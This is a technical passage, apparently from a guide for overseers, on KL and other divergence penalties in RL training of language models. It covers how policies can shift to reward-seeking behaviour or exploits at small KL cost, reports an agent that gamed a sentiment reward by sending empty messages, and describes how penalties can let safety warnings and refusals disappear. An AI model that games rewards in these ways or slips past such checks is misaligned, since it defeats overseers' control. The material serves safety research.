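Some training runs penalise the per-token average. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), about a model for catalytic materials, divides the summed log ratio by the response length and describes the result as equivalent to an estimate of the KL between the two policies, but it is that estimate divided by the length. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the switch to compliance would be 0.59 points of reward under the total and about 0.001 under the 500-token average. A larger β can make up the difference at one length, but the penalty for the switch will still be smaller in a longer response.

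*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides good evidence that a few tokens can matter this much. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At more than 98% of token positions, one version had almost the same next-token distribution as the base model, as measured by JS. For another, trained with fewer constraints, the figure was over 83%.

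The team then had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and replaced some of its tokens with the first trained version's choices at positions where the two models differed most. About 38 substitutions per response, less than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly the trained version's own score. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained version's responses lowered accuracy back to 8%, though most of those tokens were plausible choices. The experiment measured mathematical ability, not safety, but a monitor that averages over tokens would have the same trouble detecting a few consequential changes in either.

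A token's position in the reply also matters. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports that most of the KL divergence from common safety training methods falls on the first few tokens, so an overseer should expect to see such training reversed there. For agents that act in an environment, the unit of comparison can also be the distribution of states and actions they visit, known as the occupancy measure.

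### Staying close to an imitation

The usual reference model in RLHF is a network trained to predict what people write, so it only approximates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a policy that stays close to this approximation also stays close to the people being imitated. It may not, because KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance from A to C is never more than the distance via B.

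To prove this, suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action. The imitation and the new policy are identical: both take that action with probability ε/2, where 0 < ε ≤ 1, and otherwise follow the trusted policy. Then KL(new ‖ imitation) is zero and KL(trusted ‖ imitation) is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, but KL(new ‖ trusted) is infinite.

With ε = 0.01, the imitation does the forbidden thing once in 200 responses, but its score is only 0.005 nats. Learning by prediction minimises KL(trusted ‖ imitation), which is an average over what the trusted policy does. It therefore does little to reduce the small probabilities the imitation gives to things the trusted policy never does, and a reward-seeking agent can amplify them.

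Their main theorem shows that more data does little to fix this in unfamiliar situations, even for an ideal learner. The learner is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical predictor that predicts using every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. For any hypothesis about how the human demonstrators behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until a certain event first happens, and then predicts near-perfect pursuit of reward. If the event isn't in the data, no amount of data can distinguish the two hypotheses.

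If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original hypothesis. When the event happens, the imitation gives reward-seeking behaviour at least that much probability, and switching to it uses at most Δ × log 2 nats of the agent's budget, however long the behaviour lasts. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2, which gives a looser bound.) At 20 bits, the switch uses at most 14 nats. The agent can also wait for the event without using any of the budget, by copying the imitation until then.

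The bound does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More data uses up the simplest novel events, which makes Δ larger. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, citing earlier theoretical work. Their argument also depends on Δ being small. Part of Δ is the length of a program that outputs a number, which depends on the probability of the whole history so far. They concede that this term is hard to interpret, though the choice of target reward leaves some room to simplify it. If the term is large, the theorem permits a much looser KL limit.

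### The teacher that stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training, played the student and was also the agent's reference model. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was, as scored by DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. An episode lasted 256 tokens.

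The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty per token. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They then switched to a hard limit on the KL of the whole episode and did three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent learned to collect much less reward than in the others.

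The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early to switch to sending empty messages. When the teacher is silent, the student's reply is empty too, and the classifier scores it as neutral, which gives a reliable reward of 0.5. After several empty messages, the reference model assigns a high probability to another, so continuing the silence uses almost none of the budget. The agent later used some of its budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which let it fit more replies into the episode. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for complete silence or the spacing change, but it used nearly all of it to get partway there.

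Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, judge pairs of transcripts. The less optimised teacher usually won:

| Comparison | More optimised teacher "better" | More optimised teacher "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the episode length to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token. Yet empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. If KL per token were the right guide, the agent should have behaved more like the base model. This result strongly supports Cohen and colleagues' advice that practitioners think in terms of total KL.

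The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory about imitation. A 10-nat budget is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is reasonable, but they did not measure the agent's divergence from real teachers. They also acknowledge that the base model and the agent are too weak to test the theorem directly, and that silence is simple for some reason other than maximising reward, which is the reason the theorem gives.

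A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested penalising deviation at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole text. A summary such as "the teacher says nothing" would then stand out, though the commenter had not tested the idea and was unsure whether unusual summaries would get low probabilities.

Learned references can also be too strict. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference was a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. The network became more certain of its predictions away from the demonstrations, when it should have become less certain. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ². A difference of 0.1 therefore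 gives a KL of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1, and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. These large penalties pulled the robots towards bad predictions and made training unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. An overseer can't assume that any error in a learned reference will make it too permissive, and should test it on unfamiliar inputs before relying on it.

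### Total variation does worse

KL fails here, and Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation, despite its simpler guarantees, is worse, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. If an agent maximises reward within a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward.

Total variation counts a percentage point of moved probability the same wherever it goes. The agent therefore takes probability from poorly rewarded responses and puts all of it on the best one. With a limit of 0.05, it can exploit a flaw in the reward in 5% of its responses, even if the trusted policy never does. Any finite KL limit would rule that out, because the KL would be infinite. If the trusted policy exploits the flaw once in a million responses, raising that rate to 5% requires a KL of at least 0.49 nats but a total variation of only 0.05.

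The theorem is about training against a limit, so it isn't a reason to avoid using total variation to report drift in a system that nobody is optimising to stay under the limit.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL and changing the reference. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. Suppose three hypotheses remain:

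| | Ordinary answer | Answer with a warning | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A (weight 45%) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B (weight 45%) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hypothesis C (weight 10%) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Pessimistic reference | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, which gives the exploit a 1% chance, so an agent could make the exploit certain with a divergence of 4.6 nats. Under the pessimistic reference, no finite limit on divergence would allow this. The pessimistic probabilities add up to 0.85, and the imitator asks a human for help the remaining 15% of the time.

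If the true demonstrator is in the set of hypotheses, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. KL to the pessimistic reference is then at least as large as KL to the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. A suitable rule for choosing the set keeps the true demonstrator in it at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ the designer picks. Cohen and others showed earlier that requests for help become rare, in the sense that the sum of their cubed probabilities over infinite time is finite.

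Like the imitator, the agent must be free to decline to act, but an ordinary reference model gives that option zero probability, which would make reverse KL infinite. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies language models that can stop partway through a line of reasoning, leaves the option out and computes KL over the other tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. A fixed reward for stopping then controls how often the model stops.

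The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that tying an AI closely to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The response was that rewards generalise further than behaviour. For example, people might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if no human would have tried the steps that led to it.

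### Later work

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a similar method that can run on existing models. It draws a candidate response from one of several models chosen at random. The chance of accepting the candidate is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all of them. If three models give a response probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1, and s is 2, that chance is about 3%. After R rejections the method abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. However, even harmless language models may agree so little that the method abstains too often.

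Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL limit. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does if L is large enough. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, and the agent, like Solomonoff induction, is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor that lacks the same restraint.

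Mentors are also expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that can abstain but have no mentor to ask. It finds that these agents have no safe way to learn when acting is worthwhile if every input is far from anything familiar.

Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic instead of the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests this with and without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty made results much worse with an ordinary reward model but better with the pessimistic one, even though the latter policy ended up far from the reference. A large KL is therefore a sign that the model may be producing outputs for which the reward is unreliable, but it is not harmful in itself. How seriously to take it depends on how far the overseer trusts the reward on those outputs.

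## Choosing the direction of KL in a training penalty

Some developers replace the usual reverse KL penalty with forward KL. The two are nearly equal when the model changes little, but training for reward can change it a lot, and then the direction is important. Reverse KL does little to stop a model from losing behaviors the reference model had, while forward KL does little to stop it from gaining new ones.

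### The best policy under each penalty

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or divides it among any that tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. For example, if readers liked one poem best, the model would give that poem to everyone who asked for one.

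To find the best policy under a reverse KL penalty, define a target distribution

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and substituting gives

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy π, and the KL on the right is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and training with a reverse KL penalty amounts to minimising a second reverse KL, between the policy and π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the identity to go from a desired distribution to a reward. If the reward is β times the log ratio of the desired distribution to the reference, the best policy is exactly the desired distribution.

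Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior, which training approximates. This reading distinguishes having the wrong target from failing to reach the target in training. Much of the disagreement about the direction of KL comes from confusing these two problems. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading gives little help in choosing β.

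Under forward KL, the best policy has a different shape. Adding a little probability to response y earns reward at the rate r(y) and reduces the penalty at the rate β × ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum, these two rates must have the same sum for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help. If Λ is that sum, then

π(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this solution. Λ is the value, slightly above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one.

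Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. With a reverse KL penalty and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by exp(10), about 22,000, so the unrewarded answer's probability falls to 0.0045%. With a forward KL penalty and the same β, the unrewarded answer's probability is 0.05/Λ, where Λ is the constant that makes the two probabilities sum to 1. Here Λ is 1.0525, which gives 4.75%.

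| β | Loser's share under reverse KL | Loser's share under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.75% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0.50% |

When β is small, cutting it tenfold also cuts the loser's share about tenfold under forward KL. Under reverse KL, the share shrinks exponentially as 1/β grows.

A single rule covers both cases and several other f-divergences. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, show that at the best policy

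r(y) = β × f′(π(y)/ref(y)) + a constant

so the difference in reward between two responses equals β times the difference in f′, the slope of f. For reverse KL the slope is log t + 1, and for forward KL it is −1/t, where t is the density ratio. As a response disappears and t approaches zero, −1/t falls far faster than log t, which is why forward KL holds on to old responses. As a response becomes much more common, log t keeps rising but −1/t levels off just below zero, so forward KL offers almost no further resistance. The rule also covers JS, but not total variation or chi-squared, under which the best policy can drop a response altogether.

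### What each penalty lets through

The table below applies the same rule to habits that an overseer cares about. In each row, the change raises the reward by one point and β is 0.1. The last column adds a forward KL penalty, also with a β of 0.1, to the reverse one.

| Behaviour | Reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety warning that costs a point | 1% | 0.00005% | 0.09% | 0.11% |
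| A refusal that costs a point | 99% | 0.45% | 9.9% | 23% |
| An exploit that earns a point | 1 in a million | 2.2% | 90% | 0.8% |
| An exploit the reference never produces | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |

With a reverse KL penalty, the warning nearly disappears, showing up in about one in 2.2 million responses. Dropping the warning adds only 0.01 nats of reverse KL, which is a penalty of 0.001 points, compared with a reward of one point. With a forward KL penalty, the warning remains in about one in 1,100 responses. That is still a large loss, but a monitor with a reasonable sample could find the warning, and later training could restore it more easily.

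Forward KL has the opposite weakness, as the exploit shows. To give the exploit 90% of the probability, the policy cuts every other response to a tenth of its former probability. This produces a forward KL of 2.3 nats and a penalty of 0.23 points, which is less than the 0.9 points of reward the policy gains. How rare the exploit used to be hardly affects this comparison. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the forward KL optimum can even give probability to responses that the reference never produces, as long as they have the highest reward. Forward KL excludes an exploit of this kind only if its reward is less than β. At β = 0.1, an exploit with a reward of 0.2 points can still make up half of all responses under forward KL, whereas reverse KL excludes it entirely.

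These are the best possible policies, and training may not reach them. A training run that samples its own responses must sample a one-in-a-million exploit before it can reinforce it. But forward KL doesn't make that discovery less likely, and it does little to stop training from reinforcing the exploit afterwards.

Combining the two penalties protects against both changes, but only if the reverse KL part keeps its full weight. With a β of 0.05 on each, the exploit would account for 79% of responses. None of the penalties in the table preserves the refusals, so a developer can't rely on a penalty to preserve a behavior that consistently lowers the reward.

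### Why "mode-seeking" is misleading

Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one common way of solving a problem. Many papers on language models conclude from this that a reverse KL penalty makes a model give only one kind of answer and that a forward KL penalty preserves every kind.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the textbook result to models too simple to fit their target. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it across both. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match the target by minimising either divergence. An experiment by Go and colleagues supports this. When the model could represent their target exactly, it lost variety early in reverse KL training but later recovered it.

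The direction of the KL penalty is also distinct from the direction in which training approaches its target. Training with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to π*, as the identity above shows. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimizing the forward KL to any fixed target, so the textbook description of forward KL need not apply to this penalty.

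In both formulas for the best policy, the factor that multiplies the reference probability depends only on the reward. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their original ratio under either penalty, whatever β is. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 2% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, the best policy under reverse KL with β = 0.1 uses the common method 94% of the time and the rare one 6%, three times its original share. At the exact optimum, then, reverse KL suppresses only the answers with lower rewards, although *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to explore rare methods, describes reverse KL training as sharpening existing modes and suppressing rare ones.

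Small differences in reward are a more serious threat to variety. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a reward gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. If two answers start out equally likely, reverse KL makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Forward KL, with only those two answers, reduces the factor to about 200, but the worse answer would still appear only about once in 200 responses.

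When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer the trained model gives more often. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the more frequent answer changes at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it changed somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. It adjusts the reward of every answer above a quality threshold to offset the answer's low reference probability, so that all these answers become equally likely. They report better quality and diversity with language models and models that design molecules. The method is risky when the reward is unreliable. If the usual good answer has a reference probability of 10%, a one-in-a-million exploit that passes the threshold receives a bonus of 1.15 points at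 β = 0.1. The method would then make the exploit as common as the good answer.

Although equal rewards preserve proportions, models trained on problems with checkable answers lose variety. One likely reason is sampling. A method that the model uses 2% of the time appears in only about 28% of groups of 16 responses. In the other groups, training reinforces the common method and the rare one becomes less likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference, not to prevent collapse.

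### Experiments that compare the directions

Go and colleagues made the first broad comparison on language models in 2023. Their method, f-DPG, fixes the target distribution and trains a model towards it by minimising a chosen f-divergence. They mostly used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In one task, the target was the π* of an ordinary reverse KL penalty, with a reward from a sentiment classifier and β = 0.1. Training by reverse KL produced the most positive text but also the least varied, and it moved the model furthest from the original. It reached a low reverse KL to the target but did badly on the other three divergences they measured. Training by forward KL, JS or total variation reduced all four.

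Across the tasks Go and colleagues tested, reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference well but with little variety, while forward KL tended to give more variety but satisfy it less well. JS consistently gave a good compromise. The ranking held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. However, forward KL training did worse than the others when the task was to include a particular word, such as "Wikileaks", which the original model used in about eight texts per million. This was true even when the score was forward KL itself. Go and colleagues suspect noisy training signals were the cause.

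These results are about how training reaches one fixed target. They don't show what happens when a developer changes the penalty, because that also changes the target.

Wang and colleagues did change the penalty. They extended direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO assumes a reverse KL penalty, and their f-DPO replaces it using the slope rule above. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness:

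| Penalty | Picks the preferred answer | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more variety. Forward KL scores highest on both, but part of its variety probably reflects how little it had learned, since a coin toss would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time. JS is nearly identical to reverse KL here. In separate tests on film reviews with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Wang and colleagues found that forward KL and JS made training unstable when they subtracted the penalty from the reward. Optimising the penalty as a separate term worked better.

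The best evidence for forward KL and JS comes from *The Choice of Divergence*, which tests them in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, then tests it on Bird, the benchmark it was trained for, on Spider, another SQL benchmark, and on mathematics. When the model gets several attempts at a problem, the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so producing a range of solutions can raise the score.

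| | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| No penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL performed almost the same on the task the model was trained for. On the other tasks, forward KL and JS preserved much more of the model's original ability than reverse KL did. In mathematics, reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

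The runs differed in more than the direction of KL. The forward KL and JS runs applied the penalty only to prompts that the original model had solved at least six times in eight, leaving the rest unrestricted. They also used stored, correct responses from the original model. With one stored response per prompt, minimising forward KL is the same as supervised training on that response. The reverse KL run used a penalty weight of 0.01, because weights above 0.02 gave no improvement over training without a penalty, while the JS run in the table used 0.2. At 0.01, the JS run solved 68.1% of Bird problems in 16 attempts, fewer than the reverse KL run. The results therefore support rehearsing old skills during training, but they are weaker evidence about the direction of KL alone.

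The size of the benefit also depends on the model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics raised its average score over many attempts from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with JS. Reverse KL did not narrow the range of problems this model could solve.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and measured the share of problems solved in 16 attempts. In one matched pair of runs, reverse KL did better than forward KL on five of six benchmarks and averaged 52.4% against 47.8%. Forward KL did better on the sixth, AIME 2025, with 18.9% against 11.8%. They suggest that forward KL kept the model more random than is useful for mathematics.

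This result comes from one small model tested only on the subject it trained on, where *The Choice of Divergence* also found little advantage for forward KL. The source of the samples may matter too. Yao and colleagues estimated forward KL from the new model's own responses, so solutions the model had stopped using would rarely appear, and their loss would rarely be penalised. *The Choice of Divergence* drew samples from the original model, which still used those solutions.

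In Yao and colleagues' experiments, how training assigned the penalty to tokens made a larger difference than the direction of KL. An early token affects the text that follows, and therefore the penalties on later tokens, but the usual GRPO code penalizes each token only for its own divergence. Yao and colleagues added the later log ratios to each token's penalty. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, this raised the average over the six benchmarks from 61.8% to 72.6%, with reverse KL in both cases.

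### The theorem on strategy collapse

All of these penalties are also limited in what they can achieve. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of responses that a training step tends to reinforce or suppress together. In their tests on mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched recognisably different solution methods. They prove that, under certain assumptions, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per prompt. They also prove that good accuracy across varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Given both results, accuracy should rise for a while and then drop abruptly.

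The third theorem covers KL and JS penalties when the reference gives every strategy some probability. For any share below 100%, the best policy gives the top strategy at least that share of its probability once the ratio of the reward gap to β is high enough.

The theorem does not give the required size of the ratio, but the slope rule does for simple cases. Suppose the best strategy has a 10% share under the reference and all the others earn the same lower reward. For the best strategy to reach 99%, the reward gap must be 2.2 times β under JS, 6.8 times β under reverse KL and 90 times β under forward KL. With a gap of one point, the best strategy passes 99% when β falls below 0.45, 0.15 and 0.011 respectively. None of these penalties rules out concentration, but forward KL requires a much larger reward gap to produce it.

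*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every action keeps a probability above zero, if the reference gives every action some probability. This only seems to contradict the previous point, because a probability above zero can still be negligible. The losing answer in the earlier table has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴²%, and no user would ever see it. Both theorems are correct, but the one from Huang and colleagues is more useful to an overseer.

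Adding a penalty made little difference in these experiments. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over four mathematics and science benchmarks was 51% with plain GRPO and 52% with either KL or JS. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 31% with plain GRPO, 31% with KL and 29% with JS. All the standard methods tested on AIME 2026 eventually collapsed, including those with penalties.

Their alternative, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four different solution methods for each training problem and penalises it when one method grows faster than the others. Average accuracy rose to 60% and 35%. Adding the extra prompts to the standard methods brought little or no improvement, so the prompts did not explain the gain. The balancing penalty is itself a KL, measured from equal shares to the methods' relative growth. Like the forward KL penalty, it becomes very large when a method falls far behind.

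The theorem applies only when one strategy earns more reward than the others. If two methods always reach the right answer, the reward gap is zero and the best policy keeps their original proportions. If success rates serve as rewards and two methods succeed 80% and 70% of the time, the gap is 0.1. When β is 0.05, that gap is only twice β, which is too small for near-total concentration in the example above, but when β is 0.001, it is 100 times β.

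### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training

Reinforcement learning, which usually relies on reverse KL, seems to preserve old abilities better than supervised training, which is surprising if reverse KL narrows a model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or do arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the tasks it hadn't trained for, including two safety datasets. Supervised training caused substantial forgetting, whether the example answers came from a larger model or were the model's own correct answers from before training. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached similar or higher accuracy on the target task in most cases, without a noticeable drop on the other tasks.

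Supervised training minimises a forward KL and reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises a reverse KL, both measured relative to the ideal policy for the new task. *The Choice of Divergence* instead measures forward KL relative to the old model. Forward KL can therefore increase forgetting in supervised training, where it pulls the model towards new answers, and reduce it when used as a penalty that pulls the model back towards its old ones.

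Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain their result. The ideal policy had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, learning the new task to a score of 0.9 reduced its overlap with the old peak by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, much as expected from the textbook account. When the model also had two peaks, forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact. Lambert adopts this explanation, arguing that pretrained language models contain many modes.

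Training on responses the model had just produced mattered more than the KL penalty. GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and GRPO with no KL penalty had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except with the Llama models on instruction-following. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when it used fresh responses from the model at the start of each pass through the data. The result is therefore good evidence for training on a model's own recent output, but it provides little evidence about which penalty to choose.

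The two papers also measure forgetting differently. Chen and colleagues report average accuracy, while *The Choice of Divergence* reports the share of problems solved in at least one of many attempts. A model can keep its usual way of solving a problem, and so keep its average accuracy, while losing rarer methods that appear only over many attempts. An overseer who wants to know whether a safe habit survived should measure how often it appears rather than rely on general test scores.

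### Training with no penalty

Some training recipes for problems with checkable answers omit the KL penalty. The GRPO baseline in *The Choice of Divergence* has none, and neither does DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Most of these recipes still use clipping, which removes the incentive to move a response's probability further once an update has changed it by a set proportion, often 20%. Each update starts from the latest policy, so small changes can add up to any distance from the original model.

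Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so chance during training determines which methods survive. Even a tiny reverse or forward KL penalty would favour the original proportions over other mixtures, at least at the optimum.

Removing the penalty sometimes helps. Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with and without the usual reverse KL term and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The penalty raised the average share of problems solved in 16 attempts from 49% to 51% on the smallest model and from 59% to 68% on the 4-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 65% to 62% on the largest. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation made training collapse at every size. A developer who finds that a KL penalty hurts should therefore check where it enters the calculation before removing it.

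These results are about ability in mathematics. For an overseer, the bigger problem with dropping the penalty is that the optimal policy can then rely entirely on any exploit that earns even slightly more reward than the alternatives. A program that checks answers leaves less room for exploits than a learned reward model, but a model can still pass an incomplete set of software tests without solving the task.

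### Protecting a particular habit

A developer worried about both kinds of change can keep a reverse KL penalty on all prompts and add a forward KL penalty on the prompts where a safe habit matters. The second penalty needs a stored set of good responses from the reference, such as refusals of dangerous requests and answers that contain the right warnings. The training loss then rises whenever the new model makes those responses less likely. None of the studies above tested this exact combination on safety, but *The Choice of Divergence* suggests that the stored set can be small. It applied the JS penalty only to the 692 of 8,958 training prompts that the original model solved in all eight attempts. The trained model then solved 87.2% of Spider problems within 16 attempts, against 80.6% with no penalty.

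With the JS penalty on every prompt, the model solved 90.3% of Spider problems in 16 attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below the 58.5% of plain GRPO. The researchers had stored correct answers even for problems that the original model usually got wrong, and they suspect that the new model simply copied them. Filtering the stored answers this way carries another risk on safety prompts. If the original model refuses a dangerous request only one time in eight and only that refusal is stored, the reference no longer matches the original model, and the developer can't treat a low penalty as proof that behaviour has stayed the same.

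## Choosing a penalty that limits reward hacking

Every proxy reward gives some responses the wrong score. A penalty prevents reward hacking only if the penalty for reaching those responses is larger than what the model gains from the scoring errors. The reverse KL penalty can be too small. Chi-squared, which averages the density ratio instead of its logarithm, has better guarantees as long as the reward is not too erratic. For agents that act over many steps, experiments suggest that what the penalty compares matters more than which divergence it uses.

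### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Their proof constructs a policy that exploits such errors. Take all the responses with a proxy reward above some high threshold t, and scale up their probabilities in proportion until they make up 10/t of the model's output. Each of them earns more than t, so together they contribute at least 10 to the average reward. By the two-outcome formula, the KL is less than

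(10/t) × log(1 / reference probability of a reward above t)

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t. Raising t therefore shrinks the KL divergence towards zero, while the contribution to the reward stays at 10 or more.

| Reference probability of a reward above t | Threshold t | New probability | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |
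| t⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |
| t⁻¹·⁵ | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 1 |
| t⁻¹·⁵ | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00008 | 0.1 |

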